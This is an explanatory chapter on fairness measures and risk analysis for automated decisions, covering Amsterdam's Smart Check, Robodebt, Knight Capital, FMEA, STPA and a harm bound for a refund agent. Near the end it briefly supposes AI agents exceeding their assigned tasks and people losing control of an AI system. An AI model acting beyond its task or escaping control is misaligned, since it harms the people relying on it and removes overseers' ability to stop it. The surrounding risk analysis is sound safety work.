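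In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first look. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a problem in a larger share of those it investigated, and show less bias than its caseworkers. It had good reason to worry about bias. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it later emerged that officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants.

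Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that shows how each input affects the score. An official had to confirm a flag before a full investigation began, but this safeguard works only if officials are willing to overrule the software.

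The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, the model could learn to do the same. The city admitted that deciding which cases deserved investigation was partly subjective. The training data was also very different from ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the city's welfare population.

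Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Nationality was not one of the model's inputs, but other inputs were presumably correlated with it. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

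To correct the model, the city used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data contain 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 Western cases, 40 of them labelled that way. If each of the 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as one and a quarter, the non-Western group has the equivalent of 50 cases with the label and 50 without. The opposite adjustment gives the Western group the same balance, so the model is less likely to associate the label with traits that correlate with nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

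The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly went up, and the chance of an investigation finding something barely changed. That November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The city put the cost at around €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

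*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, marks the system as out of use but still lists its advantages, including that it treats people more equally than the caseworkers' process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim was based on tests done before the pilot.

### Four measures of one model

Whether the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on which errors one counts and what total one divides them by. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures from the city's data.

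| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of the group's flags that were wrong (*false discovery rate*) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group (*false positive share*) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who did not need investigating (*false positive rate*) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

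Three of the measures make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants. It flagged more of them, wrongly flagged more of them, and was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch person whose application was in order than a Dutch person in the same position. By the false discovery rate, though, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

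Each of the four measures has merit. Equal flag rates, which researchers call *statistical parity*, keep officials from scrutinizing one group more than another. An equal false discovery rate means a flag is equally good evidence against anyone. An equal false positive rate gives people who have done nothing wrong the same protection, whatever their group.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that is wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but it made the original model's gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look smaller than the false positive rate would have. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the data, about 403 did not need investigating, and the model flagged 177 of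 them. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, about 530 did not need investigating, and the model flagged 137 of them. The false positive share was therefore 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not need investigating, was 1.7 times as high.

### Why the measures conflict

Simple arithmetic connects these measures. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, $TPR$ the system's sensitivity (or true positive rate), $FPR$ its false positive rate and $PPV$ its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right. As a share of the whole group, the system rightly flags $p \times TPR$ and wrongly flags $(1-p) \times FPR$. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones must also equal $(1-PPV)/PPV$, so

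$$\frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR} = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \quad\Rightarrow\quad FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot TPR$$

This is the base-rate formula given earlier, rearranged. It holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether software or a person makes it.

Amsterdam's figures imply base rates of about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones, and sensitivities of about 59 and 44 percent. Putting them into the formula gives back the false positive rates in the table:

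$$\text{Non-Dutch: } \frac{0.597}{0.403}\times\frac{0.333}{0.667}\times 0.592 \approx 0.44$$

$$\text{Dutch: } \frac{0.470}{0.530}\times\frac{0.396}{0.604}\times 0.444 \approx 0.26$$

Suppose the city's model had been equally reliable when it flagged applicants from either group, and had caught the same share of real cases in each. The last two factors would then be the same for both groups, and only $p/(1-p)$ would differ, at 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones. The false positive rate would still be about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. With the city's actual model, the ratio was 1.70. Its flags were more often right for non-Dutch applicants, which lowered the ratio, but it also caught a larger share of the real cases among them, which raised it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

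These base rates do not show that non-Dutch residents make more mistakes in general. Both rates are far above the 7 percent of applications that caseworkers used to flag, so they probably come from a set of cases with an unusually large share of suspicious applications. They also depend on city staff's judgments about which cases were worth investigating. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference in base rates reflects their bias, and this error affects every measure in the table.

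### What the impossibility results prove

The same conflict had caused a public argument in the United States over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

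In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used the formula above to show that both could be right. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a recorded new offence within two years. When base rates differ, an imperfect system whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot give the groups both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. If COMPAS had kept its ratings equally reliable and lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would have missed around 70 percent of the black defendants who reoffended.

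Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. The first is *calibration*, which means, for example, that among people in each group with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent have the property in question. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack the property also get the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Coming very close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

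Barocas and colleagues showed that equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration each conflict with the other two when base rates differ between groups, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts. The paper also proves that if the inputs carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, they cannot predict the outcome.

### What they leave open

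None of these theorems identifies the right measure, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the right measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a screening test leads only to a second look, the main harm may be failing to flag people who should be flagged, which is a reason to equalise false negative rates. If a flag keeps someone in jail, the false positive rate matters most. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores. An Amsterdam investigation falls between a second look and a punishment, which helps explain why reasonable people disagreed about it.

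The theorems also say little about how large the remaining gaps must be. Chouldechova found that letting the reliability of flags differ by even five percentage points greatly widened the range of error rates the software could have. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out the trade-off exactly for scores that are calibrated over the population as a whole:

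$$\delta_B + \delta_C = MSE \times \bigl(P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}1) - P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}0)\bigr)$$

Here $\delta_B$ is the weighted average gap in scores between members of the two groups with the same outcome, and $\delta_C$ is the weighted average gap in outcomes between members with the same score. $MSE$ is the model's mean squared error, and the bracketed term is the difference between group 1's share of the people who have the property and its share of those who do not. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. An adjustment that leaves $MSE$ unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to the other, while halving $MSE$ halves the total.

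A more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports makes a common overstatement when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. That comparison does fit most adjustments to an existing model. Elzayn and Goldin tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data and found that those that improved one measure tended to worsen another and enlarge the budget. The sum has a weakness as a measure of fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total can hide two large gaps.

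Designers can also treat the score and the decision separately. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed that, under certain conditions, calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. The simplest way to equalise error rates is to set a different threshold for each group, but this may not bring the improvement people expect. In a worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate equalises the false positive rates by wrongly flagging more people in that group, and nobody in the other group is better off.

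Amsterdam's reweighting reduced some disparities and worsened others, much as one would expect from the arithmetic. The gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shrank, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared relatively worse after the change. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

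A result that looks equal may be wrong if the underlying data are inaccurate. Chouldechova points out that police fail to identify many offenders, so a defendant with no recorded new offence may still have committed one. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a similar problem in hiring. Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates and seemed to reach parity, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when they measured it with data from audit studies.

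### What went wrong in Amsterdam?

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected before the first test. It heard the plan in autumn 2021, and its criticism led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes the council's contribution as "valuable input", but the council concluded in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

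That figure somewhat understates the case for screening, since Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes that could leave people in debt later. But the council's argument does not depend on any gap between groups. Even a model with equal error rates would have put every applicant under suspicion, and reweighting could not have changed that.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the system could not be fixed. He warned that balancing the results for migrants overall could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting this could do the same to a still smaller group. He also questioned whether a government may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour at all. Amnesty International similarly wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now and lawmakers to ban them (van Trigt, 2026).

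Others thought the model needed more work. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for live applications, which is unsurprising given how many of the training cases were suspicious. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but might not have removed the new bias against women and Dutch applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

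Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that, among 800 men and 800 women, the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large, about 22 percent, would arise about 15 percent of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women, that chance would be about 3 percent. A pilot of 1,600 applications is barely large enough to detect a bias of this size, let alone a bias against migrant women or single parents in one district. More testing might have settled the matter, but it would have harmed the people investigated in the meantime.

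People also disagree about what the city should have compared the model with. When it stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise note that their theorem covers human judgment as well as software, so the impossibility results can't be used to show that a city should prefer caseworkers.

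The pilot is poor evidence on whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have prevented the city from comparing their errors on the same applications, but Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Under either account, the city was responsible for showing an improvement large enough to justify the model, and it found none. The case against Smart Check is much stronger than the case against all its possible successors.

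Human decisions can also be very unequal without anyone noticing for years. In October 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported on an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency. Its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, and the board had had the analysis since December. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV* quotes figures from the newspaper AD showing that in one region such people accounted for 44 percent of the files and 74 percent of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per file as everyone else. Like the share of applicants that Smart Check flagged, this ratio does not show how many of the fines were wrong. Someone would have to re-examine the files to find out. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its own caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

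## What is the worst that could plausibly happen?

Error rates don't measure how severe the errors are, even when researchers calculate the rates separately for each group. A false alarm that takes two minutes of a nurse's time and a missed alarm that leads to a patient's death each count as one error. Anyone estimating how much harm a system could do must first decide which kind of bad outcome they mean.

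A benefits agency might use software to decide 100,000 claims a year. The *expected outcome* is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. For this agency it might be 1,000 wrong decisions a year, most of which delay a payment by two weeks. The *reasonable worst case* is the most harmful outcome that is still plausible enough to plan for, such as a faulty update that stops payments to 20,000 households just before a holiday and takes three weeks to fix. The worst imaginable outcome might be that an attacker destroys the records and every backup, and nobody gets paid for months.

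The agency needs the expected outcome to judge whether the software is worth having and how many people to hire for appeals. It needs the reasonable worst case to decide how much emergency cash to hold and how many households one update may reach at a time. The worst imaginable outcome is a poor basis for a budget, because someone can always imagine something worse. It is still worth spending an afternoon on, since some precautions against it are cheap, such as keeping one backup offline.

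The British government plans for national emergencies using reasonable worst cases, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires each one to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence, so that officials can compare very different risks. In the scenario for a new pandemic, up to half the population falls ill, and officials estimate a 5 to 25 percent chance of this over five years. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) stresses that such a scenario does not predict what is most likely to happen, so a manager planning hospital beds for an ordinary winter should use a milder one.

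### What makes a failure severe

When a fault repeats, the total harm is roughly

$$\text{harm} = \text{faulty decisions per day} \times \text{days until someone stops it} \times \text{harm per decision}$$

A fault in an automated system can harm a very large number of people. How long the harm lasts depends on how quickly people notice the fault and act on it. The harm to each person is greatest when nobody can undo it or when the person has little to spare. For example, wrongly losing $300 will annoy a surgeon, but it may cause someone on benefits to miss the rent.

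The harm also depends on whether errors happen together. Unlike a hundred caseworkers, who make different mistakes on different days, a hundred copies of one program can all make the same mistake on the same morning and overwhelm the people who deal with complaints. Britain added "digital resilience failure" to its risk register after the global IT outage of July 2024, when a single faulty update crashed computers in many industries at once.

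On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software failure that did not involve advanced AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges.

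The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the switch that turned on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened, the eighth server took 212 customer orders and kept buying and selling, because the counter no longer stopped it when the orders were complete.

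Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading. While looking for the cause, the technology team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on the old function there too. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

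Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm for four and a half years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it began in April 2015 as a pilot to recover welfare overpayments. When a person's reported income did not match tax records, the agency calculated some debts by averaging the tax office's figures, as Services Australia describes. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the year's earnings come to A$500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 every fortnight on benefits and to owe money back.

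The error was simple, yet it went on for years. *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Recipients of Newstart, a benefit for the unemployed, and Youth Allowance, a benefit for young people, made up 75 percent of those affected, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The agency had markers on file to exempt vulnerable people or give them extra help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says staff applied these markers inconsistently and the markers often lapsed.

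APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging, but the government kept raising debts based solely on it until November 2019. This delay of nearly three years came from officials who would not stop, so faster detection would not have helped.

Robodebt's victims are still being compensated. The Federal Court approved a second class action settlement on June 23, 2026, which adds A$475 million to the roughly A$112 million paid in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports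 about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. It also reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to include refunded and cancelled debts, since those and the two settlements add up to about that much. Money cannot repair all of the harm, as two mothers in the case lost sons to suicide after the men received debt notices.

Knight needed an automatic circuit breaker that could stop its program within seconds, because people were too slow. A circuit breaker would have been useless against Robodebt, which reached only about 260 people on an average day and never did anything that an automated check would have flagged as abnormal.

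### Going through the parts one by one

After the Knight settlement, an official at the SEC (2013) said trading firms must look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, is a systematic way of asking what would happen if each component failed.

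A team from different departments lists the parts of a product, or the steps of a process, and writes down every way each one could fail, with the cause and effect. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on *severity*, *occurrence* (how often it is likely to happen) and *detection* (how hard it is to catch before it does harm, so a 10 means almost nobody would notice). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

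Researchers in the Netherlands are designing a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. A doctor sees the warning and decides what to do. Part of an FMEA for such a system might look like this, with invented scores.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rate sensor | Readings are slightly off | Model underestimates a baby's risk | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
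| Activity log | Records the wrong time | Staff spend hours correcting records | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Link to the ward alarm | Alarm does not sound | Baby with sepsis goes untreated | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The team would rightly start with the sensor, but it would then fix the log before the alarm, although only the alarm failure can kill. This happens because, when the scores are multiplied, low scores for occurrence and detection can offset the high severity score of a death. Multiplying also treats the scores as quantities when they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is not necessarily two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, and a product of 40 could equally describe a trivial fault that nobody can detect (2 × 2 × 10). A simple remedy is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. In 2019, American and German carmakers' associations replaced the product in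 their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the method to building a machine-learning model. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and list likely failures and remedies for each. One listed failure is that data from different sensors may arrive in inconsistent formats, which is similar to the JPEG and PNG problem that ruined the Toronto kidney model's first silent trial. Another is that slow data collection can leave a model trained on data from the wrong season.

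Using the method exposed some gaps. Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots in *The ML FMEA in Action*. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and looks for hazards in the whole system, and another step for constructing the answers or rewards that the model learns from. They also rewrote the scoring criteria, because the usual ones were ambiguous for machine learning. These are sensible changes. The American health software that ranked patients by predicted cost went wrong when its makers chose what to predict, and an analysis that began with the data would have started too late to cover that choice. However, the evidence that the method helps comes from its own developers.

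### Finding harm when no part is broken

FMEA starts from parts that fail, but people can also be harmed when every part works as intended. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which starts from the harm and treats accidents as failures of control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to the Dutch sepsis system.

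The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that somebody involved cannot accept. Rismani and colleagues listed the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's credibility and a breach of the patient's privacy. The analyst then identifies hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a doctor misdiagnosing a baby, and turns each hazard into a requirement to prevent it.

The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. In one hospital, the doctor controls testing and treatment, and the alert system supplies information. In another, the hospital orders doctors to follow every alert, so the arrow between doctor and software reverses and the software controls the doctor. Even if both hospitals use the same software, a false alert does more harm in the second, because the doctor may not overrule it.

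The analyst then asks how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the four kinds of unsafe control action. For a doctor who orders antibiotics, they might be as follows.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The doctor orders nothing for a baby with sepsis |
| The action itself causes a hazard | The doctor orders antibiotics for a baby who does not need them |
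| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A nurse gives the antibiotics before taking the blood sample, which can hide the bacteria |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The doctor stops the antibiotics before the infection has cleared |

Finally, the analyst asks why each of these could happen. A doctor might not order a test because the alarm is broken, which FMEA would also find. But the same thing could happen when the alarm works as designed. If it is set to catch 60 percent of cases, and does, the nurses may gradually come to treat silence as good news. When a baby among the other 40 percent looks a little pale, the doctor waits because there has been no alert. The sensor, the model and the alarm all meet their specifications, and the harm comes from what the staff believe about the system. The remedy might be a screen that shows how many cases the system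 misses, or a rule that a nurse's concern is enough to order a test.

Rismani and colleagues found several such causes, including a doctor who orders the wrong test after misunderstanding why the alarm sounded. Another is that the people preparing the data might give the model variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, as happened when Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders. Similarly, the message cancelling the gun alert at Kenwood High School was on the principal's phone. An analyst who asked how a principal might act on a cancelled alert could have found the problem before the police got involved.

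A careful FMEA team could also find these failures if it listed the doctor as a part and "misunderstands the alarm" as a way for that part to fail. But misunderstandings and bad timing are easy to forget when filling in an FMEA worksheet, whereas STPA requires people to ask about them.

STPA takes more effort, and the evidence that it is worth it is promising but limited. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If true, that is an excellent result for the effort, though it is easier to see which defects mattered after the incidents have happened. In September 2025, Mylius found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. He tried STPA on a hypothetical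 case of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. That would make it useful for writing a safety case, because hazards must be identified before they can be addressed in a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Language models can do much of the work of listing losses and hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, now long outdated, to analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. Starting from 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, they got 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then used the model to help merge the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses took minutes and cost less than $2. They say they would not otherwise have thought of some of the hazards, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions.

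They then chose three hazards to analyse in detail: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users being unable to withdraw consent. None of these would leave a hiker on a mountain in a storm. The three were only meant to illustrate the method, but they show the risk of relying on long lists, because a machine can produce a thousand hazards for the price of a coffee and it is harder to decide which ones matter.

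### How rankings go wrong

Many organisations make that decision with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Britain's register uses a five-by-five grid. A risk matrix is quick to read, and it makes people from different departments compare their worries in the same grid.

However, risks in the same box can differ greatly. In the British grid, likelihood level 3 runs from 1 to 5 percent and level 4 from 5 to 25 percent. A risk of 5.1 percent therefore shares a level with one of 24 percent, but not with one of 4.9 percent. The top impact level has no ceiling, so a disaster and one ten times as bad can fall in the same box. An analyst can also make a risk look smaller by splitting it up. A 6 percent chance of a serious data breach is at level 4, but if it is split into three causes with a 2 percent chance each, all three are at level 3.

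Multiplying likelihood levels by impact levels can give very different risks the same score. Suppose impact level 3 means harm to between 100 and 1,000 people, and level 4 means between 1,000 and 10,000. A 24 percent chance of harming 900 people might score 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, for a total of 4 × 3 = 12. A 1.1 percent chance of harming 1,100 people might score 3 × 4 = 12. The expected number of people harmed is 216 for the first risk and about 12 for the second, an 18-fold difference.

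Expected numbers can hide the difference between steady small losses and rare disasters. Suppose one benefits system makes small errors that cost people $1 million every year. A second costs them nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year. Both have an expected cost of $1 million a year, but few people would call them equally safe.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 percent. If $q_u$ is the loss that a share $u$ of outcomes do not exceed, then

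$$ES_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u\,du$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the first system has an expected shortfall of $1 million. For the second, the worst five years in every 100 include one that costs $100 million and four that cost nothing, so its expected shortfall is $20 million. Banks used to rely on a simpler measure called *value at risk*, which is the cut-off $q_\alpha$. That cut-off is zero for the second system, so a manager who looked only at value at risk would think it was the safer one. International bank rules now use expected shortfall for trading risk, for roughly this reason.

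Calculating expected shortfall requires knowing what the worst 5 percent of outcomes looks like. A benefits office with five years of records would have a 95 percent chance of never having seen the $100 million year. Without data, analysts have to estimate the tail from scenarios, and those estimates can be badly wrong. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns that organisations measure AI risk inconsistently and have incentives to underestimate it, and reports that discussions with risk and compliance staff confirmed this. A precise-looking expected shortfall based on a guess by the project's own manager may be worse than admitting "we don't know, but it could be very bad". Expected shortfall is most useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, because some of the errors cancel out.

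### Who stands to lose?

An expected shortfall of $20 million could mean that a million people lose $20 each or that 20,000 people lose $1,000 each. The *ethical matrix* shows such differences by giving each affected group its own row. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who founded an algorithm auditing company, begins her audits by asking "For whom could this fail?" O'Neil (2023) explains in *Dealing with High Impact AI* that the auditor first specifies a particular use of the system, including who uses it and for what decisions. The auditor then asks each group how the system could harm or help them, and measures those concerns to see which are real and which are most urgent.

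For the sepsis alert, a first draft might look like this.

| Group | If the system misses an infection | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | Death or lasting injury | Needless blood tests and antibiotics |
| Parents | Bereavement, or years of care | A frightening night |
| Doctors and nurses | Blame for trusting the system | Lost time, and less trust in the next alarm |
| Hospital | Lawsuits and loss of reputation | Higher costs |

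A hospital that looked only at its own row might think lawsuits and costs were the whole problem. No table can show how many frightened families are worth one saved life, but including the families in this one makes it harder to ignore them when answering that question.

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) point out in *Ethical risk for AI* that the people who decide on a risk, those who gain from it and those exposed to it may all be different. Under Robodebt, ministers and officials made the decisions, the budget stood to gain, and welfare recipients bore the risk. An ethical matrix drawn up in 2015 would have had a row for casual workers, and almost any of them could have explained that their pay changed from week to week.

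Hearing from everyone would have been harder. Community Legal Centres Australia said that some recipients could not answer the agency's letters because of disability or distress. Such people rarely turn up to consultations. An auditor who relies on volunteers will tend to miss those with the most to lose, so it is worth paying welfare advisers or disability groups to help find them.

### Is it wise to plan for the worst?

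The best argument for worst-case planning is that some losses are impossible to recover from. Suppose a firm uses a trading program that makes money on average but has a 1 percent chance each year of bankrupting it. Over 50 years, the chance of bankruptcy is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40 percent, and a bankrupt firm cannot collect the later profits included in that average. Knight's loss left it with too little capital, and within a year its parent company had merged with another trading firm. People can also suffer irreversible losses, as when a patient dies, and a family that loses its home may not recover when the refund arrives.

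The main objection is that anyone can block a useful project by describing a bad enough outcome. A fair comparison considers the worst case both with and without the system. In the worst case, the sepsis alert fails to go off and a baby dies. But babies also die of sepsis in wards with no alert, and a hospital that rejects the system for this reason may lose more of them. A driverless taxi could hit a child, but so could the human driver it replaces, and Waymo's record suggests that the human is more likely to injure someone.

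It also matters whether the worst case can be made smaller. If the benefits agency sends each update to 500 households first, a faulty update can no longer stop payments to 20,000, and the agency can base its decision mainly on the expected outcome. The worst case should come close to ruling out an option by itself only when the harm would be irreversible and nobody can find a way to cap it.

The other objection is that analysts can plan only for what they imagine. Before 2020, Britain's reasonable worst case for a pandemic was based on influenza. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024) lists flaws the inquiry found, including relying too much on that single scenario, planning to cope with a disease instead of preventing its spread, and neglecting how one emergency can set off another. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 register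 still uses reasonable worst cases, though it now has eight linked scenarios alongside 87 single risks.

AI is hard to fit into this kind of planning. A parliamentary question in February 2026 asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government uses that category for slow, continuing problems such as climate change, and assesses them by a separate method. This suits AI's gradual effects on jobs, but an AI system can also cause damage within hours. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a worst case for an agent has to include anything it is able to do, not just its assigned task.

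Nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. The British government partly addresses this kind of problem by preparing for the consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital can do the same. If the ward can care for its babies safely through a night without the alert system, it has prepared for a power cut, a bad update and at least some of the failures nobody foresaw.

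## How can design limit the damage before anyone steps in?

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds without asking anyone. The agent can pay up to 200 refunds an hour, of no more than $50 each. If it starts paying people who have no right to a refund, staff will take 70 minutes to notice and switch it off. However badly the agent behaves, the refunds can cost the shop at most

$$200 \times \tfrac{70}{60} \times \$50 \approx \$11{,}700$$

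In general,

$$\text{harm before a stop} \le \text{actions per hour} \times \text{hours to detect and stop} \times \text{most harm per action}$$

Estimating the harm from a repeated fault, as with Knight or Robodebt, requires the number of faulty decisions, which nobody knows in advance. Designers can calculate the bound without knowing what will go wrong because it uses limits they can set.

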